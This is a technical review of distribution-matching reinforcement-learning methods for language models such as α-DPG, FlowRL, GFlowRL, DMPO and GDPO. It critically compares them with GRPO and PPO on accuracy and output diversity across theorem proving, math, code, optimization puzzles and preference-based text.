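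The bounds are also uneven, with ε_low smaller than ε_high. Under the formula Liu and colleagues give, the tighter bound restricts correct answers that the policy produces too rarely, because they have a negative flow gap, like B in the example. The looser bound applies to answers that the policy produces too often. This is the reverse of their explanation, which is that uneven bounds leave more room to raise the probability of the rare correct answers. The accuracy gain shows that clipping helps, but not for the reason they give for the uneven bounds.

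### Large importance weights

Methods that aim for coverage have a related problem, because they give a rare correct answer a large weight, w = p/π_θ. In α-DPG, a correct answer that is a thousand times too rare gets a pseudo-reward of 999 at α = 0, about 31 at α = 0.5 and 1.0 at α = 0.9. Kruszewski and colleagues found that training was unstable without clipping at α of about 0.5 or lower, so they cap the pseudo-reward at 10.

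Computing w also requires dividing by Z, which here is the reference model's success rate. This rate can be tiny, and its estimate is zero when none of the sampled responses is correct. Kruszewski and colleagues therefore never let the estimate fall below 0.0001.

Z is estimated from the same four responses used for training, which limits the weights even without a cap. When Z is the average of the four unnormalized weights, the normalized weights average 1, so none can exceed 4 and the cap of 10 never takes effect. The reported instability probably arose when Z was estimated from other samples, or when probabilities differed between generation and training.

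Estimating Z from the group also weakens the correction for rare answers. If only one of the four responses is correct, it gets a weight of 4 whether it is common or rare under the current policy. In an experiment, estimating Z in advance from 128 reference samples gave no clear advantage over using four. Khalifa and colleagues instead steadied training by updating the sampling model only when the policy got closer to the target, but this requires keeping a second copy of the model in memory.

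The same problem appears when a GFlowNet loss imitates forward KL. *f-Trajectory Balance* replaces the squared residual with a family of losses, one for each f-divergence. The version for forward KL is

exp(−δ) + δ − 1

When the samples come from the policy itself, this loss has the same average gradient as forward KL, and its optimum stays the same on stored samples. But exp(−δ) equals w, so it can again become very large. At β = 0.005, rewards between 0 and 1 can produce unnormalized weights as large as exp(200), which overflows 32-bit floating point. Capping the weights at exp(20) would give all rewards above 0.1 the same weight.

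Multiplying δ by β before applying the loss prevents the overflow, but it also removes most of the covering behavior among correct answers. If a correct answer is a hundred times too rare, the ordinary forward KL loss pushes it up with a strength of 99. At β = 0.005, the tempered version pushes with a strength of 0.0233, nearly the same as the 0.0230 from the tempered squared loss, which corresponds to reverse KL. The two tempered losses still differ in how they treat the gap between correct and wrong answers.

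### Collapse during GFlowNet training

Steady gradients don't guarantee varied output. Yun and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 to write prompts for an image generator, using the reference-anchored target. With plain GFlowNet training, the prompts became more and more alike. Meanwhile, a growing share of the flow model's neurons went dormant, meaning their average activation was very low compared with the rest of their layer.

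Yun and colleagues blame the dormant neurons and the fact that a reward arrives only after the complete prompt. Their method uses three remedies:

- It periodically resets the last layer of the network that estimates the flow through each unfinished prompt. It doesn't reset the policy, because that could destabilize training.
- It replays stored prompts and chooses those with high rewards more often.
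- It gives each unfinished prompt an intermediate score based on its probability under the reference model.

The flow network is a plausible cause of the instability because its errors, unlike errors in Z, don't all cancel. The loss for each token compares the flow before the token with the flow after it. An error in the flow before the token drops out of the average on-policy gradient because that flow is the same whichever token the policy chooses. But the flow after the token depends on the choice, so an error there acts like a false reward.

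The rise in dormant neurons could still be a symptom of collapse instead of its cause. A fall in diversity isn't enough to show that training failed, since the anchored target may be narrower than the starting model. The remedies provide better evidence of failure because they leave the target unchanged. Yun and colleagues report that these remedies increased diversity, which suggests that plain training had lost variety present in the target.

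Wang, Lu and Wang (2026), in *Rooted Absorbed Prefix Trajectory Balance with Submodular Replay for GFlowNet Training*, report similar failures in language models that write molecules as strings. The models' outputs converged on the same beginnings and were biased in length. Wang and colleagues attribute this to weak feedback on early tokens and replay that favors an unrepresentative set of samples. Their method passes the final reward back to earlier prefixes and chooses samples for replay based on both reward and variety.

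On-policy training can fail when rewards are rare, even without a neural network. *Loss-Guided Auxiliary Agents for Overcoming Mode Collapse in GFlowNets* (2025) describes a chain of states where the policy can only stop or continue, with a high reward at the far end. Training on the policy's own samples failed to converge within a reasonable time. If the policy initially stops half the time at each state, it gets past 20 states only about once in a million attempts. The paper proposes using a second GFlowNet to explore states where the first has a large loss.

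Changing the divergence during training can help too. In a molecule-design test, *f-Trajectory Balance* found that α = 0.75 gave more varied molecules than ordinary trajectory balance, while α = 1.2 caused collapse. Raising α from 0.75 to 1.2 during training produced varied molecules with high rewards. Kruszewski and colleagues had proposed such a schedule to test whether the path of training affects the final model, and for molecules it seems to.

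### Are PPO and GRPO any steadier?

With fresh samples, GRPO is clearly steadier than FlowRL. Its gradients never exploded in Liu and colleagues' comparison, and it successfully trained both mixture-of-experts models on which FlowRL failed. GFlowRL removes most of FlowRL's disadvantage, partly by adopting the same kind of baseline as GRPO.

GRPO has its own problem with length. Its standard form averages the loss over the tokens of each response, so each token in a long response gets a weaker penalty for a wrong answer, or a weaker reward for a correct one, than it would in a short response. Kruszewski and colleagues avoid this by comparing their method with a corrected version, Dr. GRPO.

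The comparison changes when samples are stale, as in asynchronous training. A policy gradient then needs importance weights, which can become very large for long responses. In *Stable Asynchrony*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that a few responses with extreme weights dominate the updates of both GRPO and the plain policy gradient.

*f-Trajectory Balance* tested training language models on math problems with samples 50 training steps old. Standard GRPO was unusable at that delay, and a version of PPO with several added stabilizers gave inconsistent results across models. The trajectory balance losses worked without importance weights or clipping. FlowRL's samples were much fresher, but it lost nine points of accuracy without its importance weights, possibly because errors in its learned constant stop canceling when samples are stale, while estimating the constant from the batch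 keeps the residuals centered.

Reward maximization can also work with old samples if the trainer controls the weights. Huang and colleagues reduce the learning rate when the effective sample size is small and choose the baseline that minimizes variance. Their method stayed stable with samples up to 128 steps old. On a long tool-use task, it performed as well as training on fresh samples and took 40 percent as long.

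## How much diversity survives when answers can be checked?

A model trained against a verifier can become much more accurate and still solve nearly every problem it could solve before. In the best experiment on this question, which used formal proofs, several methods achieved this, including matching an explicit target distribution. Studies on math, code and optimization puzzles report larger advantages for distribution matching, but they mostly measure accuracy, which is a poor measure of variety.

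### Theorem proving in Lean

Kruszewski and colleagues tested α-DPG, in which α moves the training objective from forward KL (at 0) toward reverse KL (at 1). The task was to write proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a program checks every step. They started from DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model already fine-tuned on Lean code, and used about 10,000 solvable problems, holding back 200 for testing. They ran each method for 200 training steps, generating 512 proofs per step.

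The baselines included a corrected form of GRPO without a KL penalty, and three variants meant to preserve diversity. The first adds a strong KL penalty (β = 0.1). The second, pass@k training, maximizes the chance that a group of attempts contains at least one success. The third adds a rank bonus, which gives more credit to correct proofs to which the model assigns low probability.

Pass@256 is the share of test problems that the model solves at least once in 256 attempts, so the table also gives the number of problems. The last two columns measure the variety of proof steps, as explained below.

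| Method | KL penalty | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Solved, of 200 | Tactic entropy | Premise entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 55.3% | 86.5% | 173 | 2.81 | 4.14 |
| GRPO | 0 | 70.0% | 81.0% | 162 | 1.64 | 2.60 |
| GRPO, strong penalty | 0.1 | 60.7% | 87.0% | 174 | 2.67 | 3.94 |
| Pass@k training | 0.001 | 55.9% | 87.5% | 175 | 2.84 | 4.27 |
| GRPO with rank bonus | 0.001 | 67.7% | 86.0% | 172 | 2.13 | 3.23 |
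| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | – | 62.1% | 88.5% | 177 | 2.65 | 3.87 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.9 | – | 67.0% | 86.0% | 172 | 2.34 | 3.47 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.999 | – | 71.7% | 81.5% | 163 | 1.57 | 2.54 |

GRPO without a penalty raised accuracy by 15 points, but the model solved a net 11 fewer problems. With 16 or more attempts per problem, the starting model solves more problems than the GRPO model. Many problems that the starting model solved only some of the time became easy (at least 80 percent of attempts succeeded), while others were no longer solved. α-DPG at 0.999 had almost the same results, as expected, because that setting closely approximates the plain policy gradient.

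At α = 0.25, the model solved more problems than any baseline, but only four more than the starting model. Kruszewski and colleagues found that this setting made three problems unsolvable, so it must have solved seven that the starting model did not. That difference could be chance, since ten flips of a fair coin split at least that unevenly about a third of the time. Sampling luck also affects which problems count as solved, because a model that proves a theorem once in 500 attempts on average has only a 40 percent chance of proving it within 256.

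Differences between training runs seem to be even larger. At α = 0.95, 0.96, 0.97 and 0.98, the models solve 169, 172, 163 and 167 problems. The objective barely changes over that range, so most of the drop from 172 to 163 is probably noise. The error bars don't include this variation between runs, because they come from resampling the results of finished models. The result for α = 0.25 is further inflated because it is the best of 13 settings compared on the same 200 test problems. The data support the claim that low α keeps the starting model's coverage, but don't establish that it adds any.

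### Does α-DPG beat a strong KL penalty?

The strongly penalized GRPO run is the most informative baseline because its target is nearly the same as α-DPG's. It solved three fewer problems than α-DPG at 0.25, was 1.3 points less accurate, and also made only three problems unsolvable. Differences that small could easily disappear in a second run.

The case for α-DPG is better at intermediate values of α. At α = 0.75, it reached 64.8 percent accuracy, four points above the penalized run, and solved 173 problems, one fewer than that run. At α = 0.9, it kept 80 percent of GRPO's gain in accuracy and solved one fewer problem than the starting model. But the rank bonus matched that result almost exactly, and Kruszewski and colleagues tried only one strong value of β. Runs with β at 0.03 or 0.01 might show the same tradeoff.

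Pass@k training was at a disadvantage because it drew fewer problems than GRPO and α-DPG and used half their learning rate. All three generated 512 proofs per step, but pass@k training made 32 attempts at each of 16 problems, while the other two made four attempts at each of 128. Over 200 steps, it drew 3,200 problems instead of 25,600. The rank bonus run also drew only 3,200 problems and still gained 12 points, so the smaller number of problems can't fully explain why pass@k training hardly improved accuracy.

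All of these models are far from the filtered target, which never gives a wrong answer on a problem the starting model can solve. A policy that matched this target on the test problems would have a pass@1 of at least 86.5 percent. α-DPG at 0.25 closed about a fifth of the gap between 55.3 percent and that figure, and no setting closed much more than half. The penalized GRPO run fell just as far short of its own optimum. With β = 0.1, that optimum multiplies the odds of a correct proof by exp(10), or about 22,000, so it is correct more than 98 percent of the time even on a problem the starting model solves once in 256 attempts.

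The test problems were new to the models, so part of the shortfall may be a failure to generalize. But the shortfall also raises the possibility that the low-α and strongly penalized models preserved coverage simply because fine-tuning changed them less. Plain GRPO must also pass through 62 percent accuracy on its way to 70. If a GRPO checkpoint at 62 percent still solves about 175 problems, stopping early would be as good as either method.

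### Tactics and premises

A model can solve a problem without finding many different proofs of it, so Kruszewski and colleagues also measured the variety of tactics and premises in the proofs. A tactic is a command that turns a proof goal into simpler goals, and a premise is an already proven result that a proof uses. For each problem, they counted how often each tactic and premise appeared across the 256 attempts and computed the entropy of those counts. An entropy of H is equivalent to an even choice among exp(H) options.

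By that measure, the starting model used the equivalent of 63 premises and 17 tactics. GRPO reduced these to 13 and 5. The strongly penalized run kept 51 and 14, and α-DPG at 0.25 kept 48 and 14, so the penalty preserved slightly more diversity on this measure. In an extreme case that Kruszewski and colleagues examined closely, the GRPO model produced 16 identical proofs for a single problem.

A model can lose much of its variety and still solve almost as many problems. The rank bonus model used the equivalent of 25 premises, 60 percent fewer than the starting model, but solved only one problem fewer. α-DPG at 0.9 solved the same number of problems as the rank bonus model and used the equivalent of 32 premises. A mathematician who wants to compare proofs would prefer α-DPG, though either model would do if any proof is enough.

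The entropy figures exaggerate the loss of diversity because they include failed attempts. Nearly half of the starting model's proofs are wrong, and wrong proofs can contain any number of useless steps. A training method that removed every wrong proof and left the correct ones unchanged would probably lower these entropies too. The fair comparison is with only the starting model's correct proofs, which anyone can collect using the Lean checker.

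### FlowRL on math and code

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 base models with 7 and 32 billion parameters using FlowRL, PPO and GRPO, then compared the results on six math benchmarks. They averaged each model's accuracy over 16 attempts per problem. With the smaller model, FlowRL scored 35.6 percent, GRPO 32.5 and PPO 32.0. With the larger model, FlowRL scored 48.4 percent, PPO 43.3 and GRPO 38.3.

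Liu and colleagues later reported 40.9 percent on the same 7-billion-parameter model and 50.4 percent on the larger one for GFlowRL, their version without a learned partition function. The table splits the six benchmarks into two groups to show where the gains come from, and gives the average accuracy for each group in percent. The first group contains the high school competitions AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023, and the second contains MATH-500, Minerva and OlympiadBench.

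| Method | AIME and AMC, 7B | Other three, 7B | AIME and AMC, 32B | Other three, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 12.4 | 33.6 | 11.8 | 33.6 |
| PPO | 26.7 | 37.3 | 41.2 | 45.3 |
| GRPO | 29.3 | 35.7 | 38.2 | 38.5 |
| FlowRL | 26.9 | 44.3 | 39.9 | 56.9 |
| GFlowRL | 31.6 | 50.3 | 39.7 | 61.1 |

On the competition problems, FlowRL did worse than GRPO with the small model and PPO with the large one. Nearly all of its advantage comes from the other three benchmarks, where GRPO had hardly learned anything. The 32-billion-parameter GRPO model got 77 percent on AMC but only 62 percent on MATH-500, which is generally easier. On Minerva it scored 19 percent, down from 27 percent before training.

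When a model doubles or triples its score on hard problems but gets worse on others, the cause may be answer format. Answers in AIME and in the training set, DAPO-Math-17K, are always whole numbers, while the other three benchmarks also ask for fractions, formulas and measurements. The models trained with GRPO and PPO may have learned habits that suit whole numbers but lose points elsewhere, and the FlowRL model may have kept more of the base model's flexibility. That would be a real benefit of staying close to the base model, but it is different from finding more ways to solve a problem. Reading the wrong answers on MATH-500 would show whether format is the cause.

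Accuracy also rose as the target became sharper, up to a point. With η at 5, FlowRL averaged 31.3 percent, less than GRPO. It reached 34.4 percent at 10 and 35.6 percent at 15, then slipped to 35.1 percent at 30. If FlowRL's accuracy came from breadth, the broadest target, with η at 5, should have scored higher.

The code results don't depend on number formats. Zhu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model taught to reason by imitating a larger one, and tested it on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. They also reported pass@16, which allows a rough check on variety. The last column shows how much of the single-attempt failure rate disappears when the model gets 16 attempts.

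| Method | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Failures removed by 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 30.7% | 49.5% | 27% |
| PPO | 35.1% | 54.5% | 30% |
| GRPO | 32.8% | 52.3% | 29% |
| FlowRL | 37.4% | 56.3% | 30% |
| GFlowRL | 38.6% | 58.1% | 32% |

FlowRL solved more problems than GRPO, both with one attempt and with 16. But extra attempts helped the two models almost equally, so FlowRL's lead with 16 attempts seems to come from higher accuracy per attempt rather than more varied attempts.

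All the trained models, including the reward maximizers, beat the untrained one at pass@16. Sixteen attempts are too few to show that coverage survived, since the starting model in the Lean experiment caught up with GRPO at about that number. The evaluation also cut responses off at 8,192 tokens, and the untrained model tends to reason at length, so some of the improvement may come from learning to finish within the limit.

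### Asking a language model to judge diversity

To measure variety directly, Zhu and colleagues showed GPT-4o-mini all 16 attempts at each AIME problem and asked for a diversity score from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means at least 14 attempts use essentially the same approach, and 5 means no approach accounts for more than three attempts. FlowRL scored nearly twice as high as PPO, the most diverse baseline.

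Liu and colleagues repeated the measurement with another OpenAI model as the judge and got average scores over five runs of 1.21 for GRPO, 1.15 for PPO, 2.64 for FlowRL and 3.93 for GFlowRL. PPO was now the least diverse method, although its difference from GRPO is too small to be meaningful. Both judges scored FlowRL and GFlowRL much higher than GRPO and PPO.

Liu and colleagues argue that the gap between GFlowRL and the baselines is five times the judge's variance of 0.53. The gap should instead be compared with the standard deviation, 0.73, and it is a little under four times that. This is still far too large to be judge noise, but it is less clear what the judge was scoring.

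The judge rated all 16 attempts together, although most were wrong. The 7-billion-parameter FlowRL model's attempts at AIME problems were correct 13 percent of the time, or about two of every 16. A model that fails in 14 different ways gets a higher diversity score than one that makes the same mistake 14 times, though it is no more useful to someone who wants a solution. The judge also had instructions to look for even subtle differences in method, which may raise the scores of models whose writing is merely less uniform.

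Two simple changes would make the scores more informative. The judge could rate only correct attempts, on problems that every model solves often enough to provide several. The comparison could also include the model before fine-tuning, which neither study scored. If that model also gets a 4, a high score after fine-tuning may just mean that the model's errors are as varied as they were before.

Zhu and colleagues' tests at two sampling temperatures provide a less subjective, though indirect, measure of diversity. Raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.0 makes a model choose unlikely tokens more often, which lowers accuracy most when its token probabilities are spread out. Math accuracy fell from 23.0 to 18.2 percent for the model before fine-tuning, but by only 0.3 points after GRPO and 0.8 points after FlowRL. This suggests that FlowRL's choices are nearly as concentrated as GRPO's and much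 more concentrated than the original model's, which fits the very low effective temperature of FlowRL's length-normalized loss.

### How much of GFlowRL's gain comes from its loss?

GFlowRL beat GRPO by 8.4 points with the 7-billion-parameter model and by 12.1 points with the 32-billion-parameter one. These are the largest leads over GRPO on math at either size, but they come from the least controlled comparisons. Like the FlowRL scores, the PPO and GRPO scores match those that Zhu and colleagues had published, so they probably come from the same runs, which used eight responses per prompt. The settings that Liu and colleagues list include 16 responses per prompt, a penalty for overlong responses, a filter that selects prompts by accuracy and a different sampling temperature for evaluation. Changes like these can add several points whichever loss is used. For example, dropping prompts with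 only wrong responses greatly improved the plain policy gradient in an earlier comparison with RAFT.

GFlowRL's lead was much smaller on the two mixture-of-experts models, which had new GRPO runs. Average math accuracy on the 30-billion-parameter model was 74.5 percent before training, 75.8 percent after GRPO and 78.3 percent after GFlowRL. On the 235-billion-parameter model, GFlowRL beat GRPO by about one point, with 30 training steps instead of 100. These models started out strong, which left less room for improvement, but the results are also consistent with part of the larger leads coming from other parts of the training recipe.

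One comparison by Liu and colleagues appears to show a large gain in coverage. They gave two 14-billion-parameter models 16 attempts at each of 408 Codeforces programming problems. One model was trained with GFlowRL and the other, DeepCoder, with an improved GRPO recipe. The GFlowRL model solved 108 problems that DeepCoder did not, and missed only two that DeepCoder solved.

The published examples suggest a more mundane explanation, which is that DeepCoder's failures seem to be unfinished answers or failures to extract the code. Neither has much to do with the variety of a model's ideas. In five of the examples, GFlowRL succeeds and DeepCoder fails. DeepCoder produced no executable code in three of those five, and the other two show fragments of reasoning or rough code. One of the problems needs only a few lines of arithmetic, yet GFlowRL solved it in 93 percent of its attempts and DeepCoder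 in none, although DeepCoder's contest rating is only 112 points lower.

An artificial test gives clearer support for the loss itself. Liu and colleagues trained small models on a target distribution with three separate peaks in 100 dimensions. After 500 steps, GRPO's samples were concentrated on one peak, FlowRL's were spread almost evenly with no visible peaks, and GFlowRL's covered several peaks. Because the target is known, it is clear what a good result looks like. But GRPO isn't designed to match a distribution, and the small models learned from scratch, while a language model starts from a pretrained distribution.

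### DMPO on optimization puzzles

Li and colleagues tested DMPO, which adds a distribution-matching term to GRPO, on NP-hard problems such as finding the shortest tour through a set of cities, where many solutions are valid but their quality varies widely. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on 10,000 puzzles, presented as text or images, and a math model on a separate set of problems. ClipCov, a competing method, limits updates to certain tokens to keep the policy from becoming deterministic. The success rate is the share of puzzles for which the model finds a valid solution. The quality ratio compares each solution with one from a conventional algorithm and counts an invalid solution as zero. All figures are percentages.

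| Method | Success, text | Quality, text | Success, images | Quality, images | Math accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 83.4 | 40.1 | 55.7 | 38.4 | 42.5 |
| ClipCov | 87.2 | 41.3 | 56.4 | 38.3 | 42.3 |
| Pass@k training | – | – | 62.7 | 34.8 | – |
| FlowRL | – | – | 58.6 | 38.9 | 40.2 |
| DMPO | 83.3 | 43.9 | 61.9 | 43.1 | 44.5 |

DMPO found better solutions than GRPO on average, but the gain in text form varied by category. DMPO led by about 11 points in two of the five categories but trailed GRPO in the graph category, 25.6 to 30.5.

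A model that always gave the single best tour would have a quality ratio of 100 percent and no variety, so a higher ratio is not evidence of diversity. Li and colleagues reason that a collapsed policy gets stuck on the first valid solution it finds, so better solutions imply more exploration during training. That is plausible, but the gain could have other causes. On the image puzzles, GRPO's responses shrank from about 600 tokens to fewer than 200, while DMPO's stayed near 400, and a model that reasons for longer may simply find better solutions.

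Li and colleagues also measured how performance grows with more attempts. With 16 attempts instead of one, GRPO's success rate rose from 54.7 to 96.0 percent and DMPO's from 57.7 to 97.9 percent. The quality of the best solution in 16 attempts was 51.9 percent for GRPO and 58.3 percent for DMPO. They took these results as proof that GRPO had collapsed and DMPO had not.

However, GRPO was clearly still producing different answers, because its failures fell from 45 to 4 percent with repeated attempts. A model that repeated one answer would fail on the same puzzles every time. DMPO did find better answers, which is useful, but it started with an advantage in quality. (Li and colleagues report a quality ratio of 25.9 percent for a single DMPO attempt in this test and 43.1 percent in their main results, so the two tests can't have used the same conditions.) Counting distinct near-optimal tours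 would answer the question directly, since a program can tell whether two tours are the same.

The matching term also did little without the GRPO loss, reaching a quality ratio of 38.5 percent compared with GRPO's 38.4. The gain therefore depends on combining the two. It is unclear how broad the term's target is, because the paper recommends a temperature near 1 in one place and 1/15 in another. If two solutions differ by 0.2 in quality ratio, the better one gets 1.2 times the other's share at a temperature of 1 and 20 times at 1/15.

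None of the methods in this study used a KL penalty toward the reference model, and Liu and colleagues also report a penalty of zero. Beating a baseline without a penalty shows only that distribution matching is better than no protection against lost diversity. Of the four experiments, only the Lean one included a strong penalty, which did nearly as well as distribution matching.

### FlowRL in other hands

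Li and colleagues' math results are also an independent test of FlowRL, since their team doesn't overlap with the one that developed it. (GFlowRL shares two authors with FlowRL.) They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 46,000 problems, using the same group size and learning rate as Zhu and colleagues. FlowRL averaged 40.2 percent and GRPO 42.5, whereas Zhu and colleagues had found FlowRL three points ahead. On the image puzzles, the two methods were almost equal in quality.

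Here GRPO scored 83.8 percent on MATH-500 and FlowRL 82.4 percent, a narrow reversal on a benchmark where FlowRL had previously had one of its biggest wins. We would expect this if FlowRL's earlier advantage came from a quirk of the training set. But the starting model was different too, and Li and colleagues had less reason to tune FlowRL carefully because they were promoting a rival method. The same caution applies to the GRPO baselines in the FlowRL study.

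Chance could also explain part of the reversal. The math scores in all three studies appear to come from one training run per method. Averaging 16 or 32 attempts per problem gives a precise score for a trained model, but it doesn't measure how much the score would change if the training were repeated. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so FlowRL's lead of 1.9 points over GRPO on the 2024 edition amounts to about half a problem. Three or more runs of each method, with a tuned KL penalty for GRPO, would show whether a gap of two or three points in either direction reflects a real difference between the methods.

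## How much diversity survives on open-ended prompts?

On open-ended prompts, some methods that match a target distribution produce more varied text than methods that maximize reward, but the evidence is much weaker than for proofs. No program can check a story or a piece of advice, so the scores usually come from a learned reward model, which rates some bad responses too highly. The experiments are few and small, and different measures of diversity often give conflicting results.

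### Human preferences as a target

A reward model usually learns from pairs of responses in which a person has marked the better one. The standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that the chance of a person preferring y₁ to y₂ is

P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))]

A response's strength is exp(r), and the odds that people prefer one response to another are the ratio of their strengths. If 70 percent of people prefer y₁ to y₂, then y₁ is 2.33 times as strong and its reward is 0.85 higher. Luce's choice rule extends this to any number of options by giving each one a probability proportional to its strength. A model that samples in proportion to exp(r) therefore produces each response as often as people would choose it, under this rule, if they could pick from every possible response.

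Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call this preference matching and argue for it on grounds of fairness. Suppose someone asks for a drink suggestion, and 51 percent of people prefer coffee to tea. A model that maximizes reward always suggests coffee, while one that matches preferences suggests tea 49 percent of the time. Xiao, Li and colleagues prove that an entropy bonus with a weight of exactly 1 produces preference matching, and that a KL penalty does not. If 70 percent of people prefer coffee but the reference model suggests tea nine times as often, the target with a KL penalty at β = 1 gives coffee only 21 percent of the two drinks' combined probability.

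Preference matching suits matters of taste better than matters of quality. If 90 percent of people prefer a clear explanation to a muddled one, a matching model that produces one of the two will still produce the muddled one 10 percent of the time. Xiao and colleagues require matching only for prompts without a single correct answer. Even on those prompts, a 90–10 split can mean that one person in ten has different tastes, or that everyone misjudges one comparison in ten. The reward model can't distinguish these cases from the totals alone.

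### Shifting and scaling the reward

Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt doesn't change an exponential target, because the constant cancels when dividing by Z. Bradley–Terry rewards are learned from comparisons between responses to the same prompt, which determine only differences in reward, so they include an arbitrary constant that can vary from prompt to prompt. Literal proportionality, p ∝ r, has no clear meaning for these rewards because the probabilities would depend on that constant.

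The scale of the rewards matters because doubling every reward squares the strengths, turning a 70–30 preference into 84–16. Dividing the rewards by β = 0.1 makes the same 70–30 preference into odds of about 4,800 to 1. Only β = 1 reproduces the reward model's predicted preferences, and those match people's real preferences only if the model is neither overconfident nor underconfident. Xiao and colleagues treat β as adjustable because r/β may be closer to the true reward than r is. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) instead assumes that a response's strength is its probability under an ideal language model, raised to a power γ. The ideal distribution is then proportional to exp(r/γ), which still requires a value for γ.

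### Preference matching in practice

When Xiao and colleagues trained OPT-1.3B, a small language model, toward exp(r) without an anchor, it stopped writing natural text. Its perplexity was 2,344, compared with about 7 with a KL penalty. A perplexity of 2,344 means that each token was about as unpredictable as an even choice among 2,344 options. Xiao and colleagues suggest that meaningless strings vastly outnumber meaningful ones and that the reward model may score them badly, which fits the arithmetic in the first section. Llama-2-7B was damaged much less, with a perplexity of 7.2 instead of 5.5.

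Their remedy removes the reference model from the target wherever the reference probability is at least a threshold α, and keeps the KL penalty elsewhere. They tested thresholds from 0.1 to 0.5. A 100-token response almost never has a probability that high, so the rule presumably applies to single tokens. In that case, a predictable token no longer reduces a response's weight, which favors long responses. This may be why Llama-2-7B's average response grew from 108 to 254 tokens at β = 1 and α = 0.3.

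Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of responses and compared the model's relative probabilities with the reward model's predicted preferences. The average KL divergence between them fell from 2.23 with the ordinary penalty to 1.57 with the remedy, which is still far from a match. For a pair with a 70–30 preference, giving all the probability to one response chosen at random would produce an average divergence of only 0.78.

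The remedy also lowered the reported entropy in all nine settings, for example from 1.05 to 0.79 in the case above. These figures seem to be averages per token, so the longer responses may still have had more total entropy. The remedy matched predicted preferences more closely but didn't clearly increase diversity.

### Ideas with many wordings

Luce's rule treats every option as separate, so it can give near-copies too much combined probability. In the classic example, a traveler is equally likely to take a car or a red bus. If the bus company adds a blue bus that differs only in color, the rule gives each option a third, and the share of bus trips rises from a half to two-thirds.

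Unanchored targets for text have the same problem on a much larger scale, as the ten wordings of answer B showed. Long responses gain the most because the number of possible wordings multiplies with each sentence. If an extra sentence can be worded in 100 equally good ways, adding it multiplies the idea's total weight by 100, and the reward would have to fall by 4.6 to cancel this. Anchoring to the reference model avoids the problem.

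Shekhawat, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Aware Reward Scaling*, offer another solution. They convert each outcome into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar outcomes close together. For each outcome in a group, they compute the density

ρ_i = Σ_j exp(−d_ij² / 2h²)

where d_ij is the distance between outcomes i and j, and h sets how close two outcomes must be to count as similar. They divide each reward by ρ before GRPO computes the advantages. If ten of 16 responses are near-copies, each has a density of about 10 and keeps a tenth of its reward, so the ten together earn about as much as one isolated response of the same quality.

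Shekhawat and colleagues tested policies that move to a point in a square with four equally good regions. GRPO always ended in the same region. Density scaling gave each region 24 to 26 percent of the probability, while a GFlowNet gave them between 19 and 32 percent. They also trained language models to rewrite prompts for an image generator, and both the prompts and the images became more varied.

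That second test measured density among the images, so two wordings that led to the same picture split the credit. Applying the method to prose would require an embedding that ignores wording but separates ideas. The method also aims to sample in proportion to the reward itself, so the reward can't be negative. A Bradley–Terry reward r, which can be negative, would have to be replaced with exp(r).

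### When the reward model is wrong

If the reward model overrates a response by e, the anchored target multiplies that response's weight by exp(e/β). Matching this target therefore spreads extra probability over all overrated responses. Pure maximization produces only the highest-scoring response, which may rank first because of an unusually large error.

Neither method is always safer. The table shows the true average reward in the four-answer example after different scoring mistakes. C's true reward is 0.8, and D is worthless.

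| Mistake | Maximization | Anchored target, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| C scores 1.02 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| D scores 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| D scores 1.1 | 0.00 | 0.17 |

Matching does better than maximization when a scoring mistake gives the wrong answer the top score, because the good answers keep some probability. It does worse when an overrated answer scores just below the top. For example, maximization never produces D, which scores 0.9, but the anchored target produces it 40 percent of the time because the reference model already favored it.

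With many responses, the temperature β determines how strongly errors affect the target. Suppose the errors among the reference model's responses are normally distributed with standard deviation σ and independent of true quality. The average error in samples from the anchored target is then σ²/β. With σ = 0.5, that is 0.25 at β = 1 and 2.5 at β = 0.1, so a sharp target favors responses with large errors much as maximization does. If true quality is also normally distributed, with standard deviation s, its average rises by s²/β, so the same share of the apparent improvement is real at every temperature. In practice, a few errors may be enormous, and these can dominate the target when β is small.

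KL-regularized reward maximization has the same target as matching, so at the same β its optimum has the same errors. Any extra protection that matching gives has to come from a broader target, a different divergence or the way training proceeds.

### GDPO

*GDPO* (Kwon, Matsunaga and Kim, 2024) is an early test of GFlowNet training on human preferences. Like direct preference optimization (DPO), it learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model. Its target combines the reference model's token probabilities with a term that favors the preferred response. As printed, that term gives every rejected response a log-reward of minus infinity, so the code presumably uses a finite value. The term also treats narrow and overwhelming preferences the same, so the target isn't exp(r) in the Bradley–Terry sense.

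Kwon and colleagues trained OPT models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters on dialogue and summarization. They measured diversity as the average distance between the embeddings of different responses. The table gives their dialogue results at three sampling temperatures and the average response length at temperature 1. IPO, CPO, SLiC and ORPO are other methods that learn directly from preference data.

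| Method | Diversity, 0.6 | Diversity, 0.8 | Diversity, 1.0 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 40.4 | 47.2 | 54.6 | 75 |
| PPO | 38.1 | 45.9 | 51.2 | 80 |
| DPO | 25.8 | 31.4 | 35.3 | 176 |
| IPO | 29.9 | 31.4 | 32.1 | 248 |
| CPO | 41.7 | 48.8 | 55.9 | 278 |
| SLiC | 40.5 | 47.2 | 55.4 | 270 |
| ORPO | 38.2 | 45.2 | 52.6 | 80 |
| GDPO | 42.4 | 50.0 | 69.0 | 69 |

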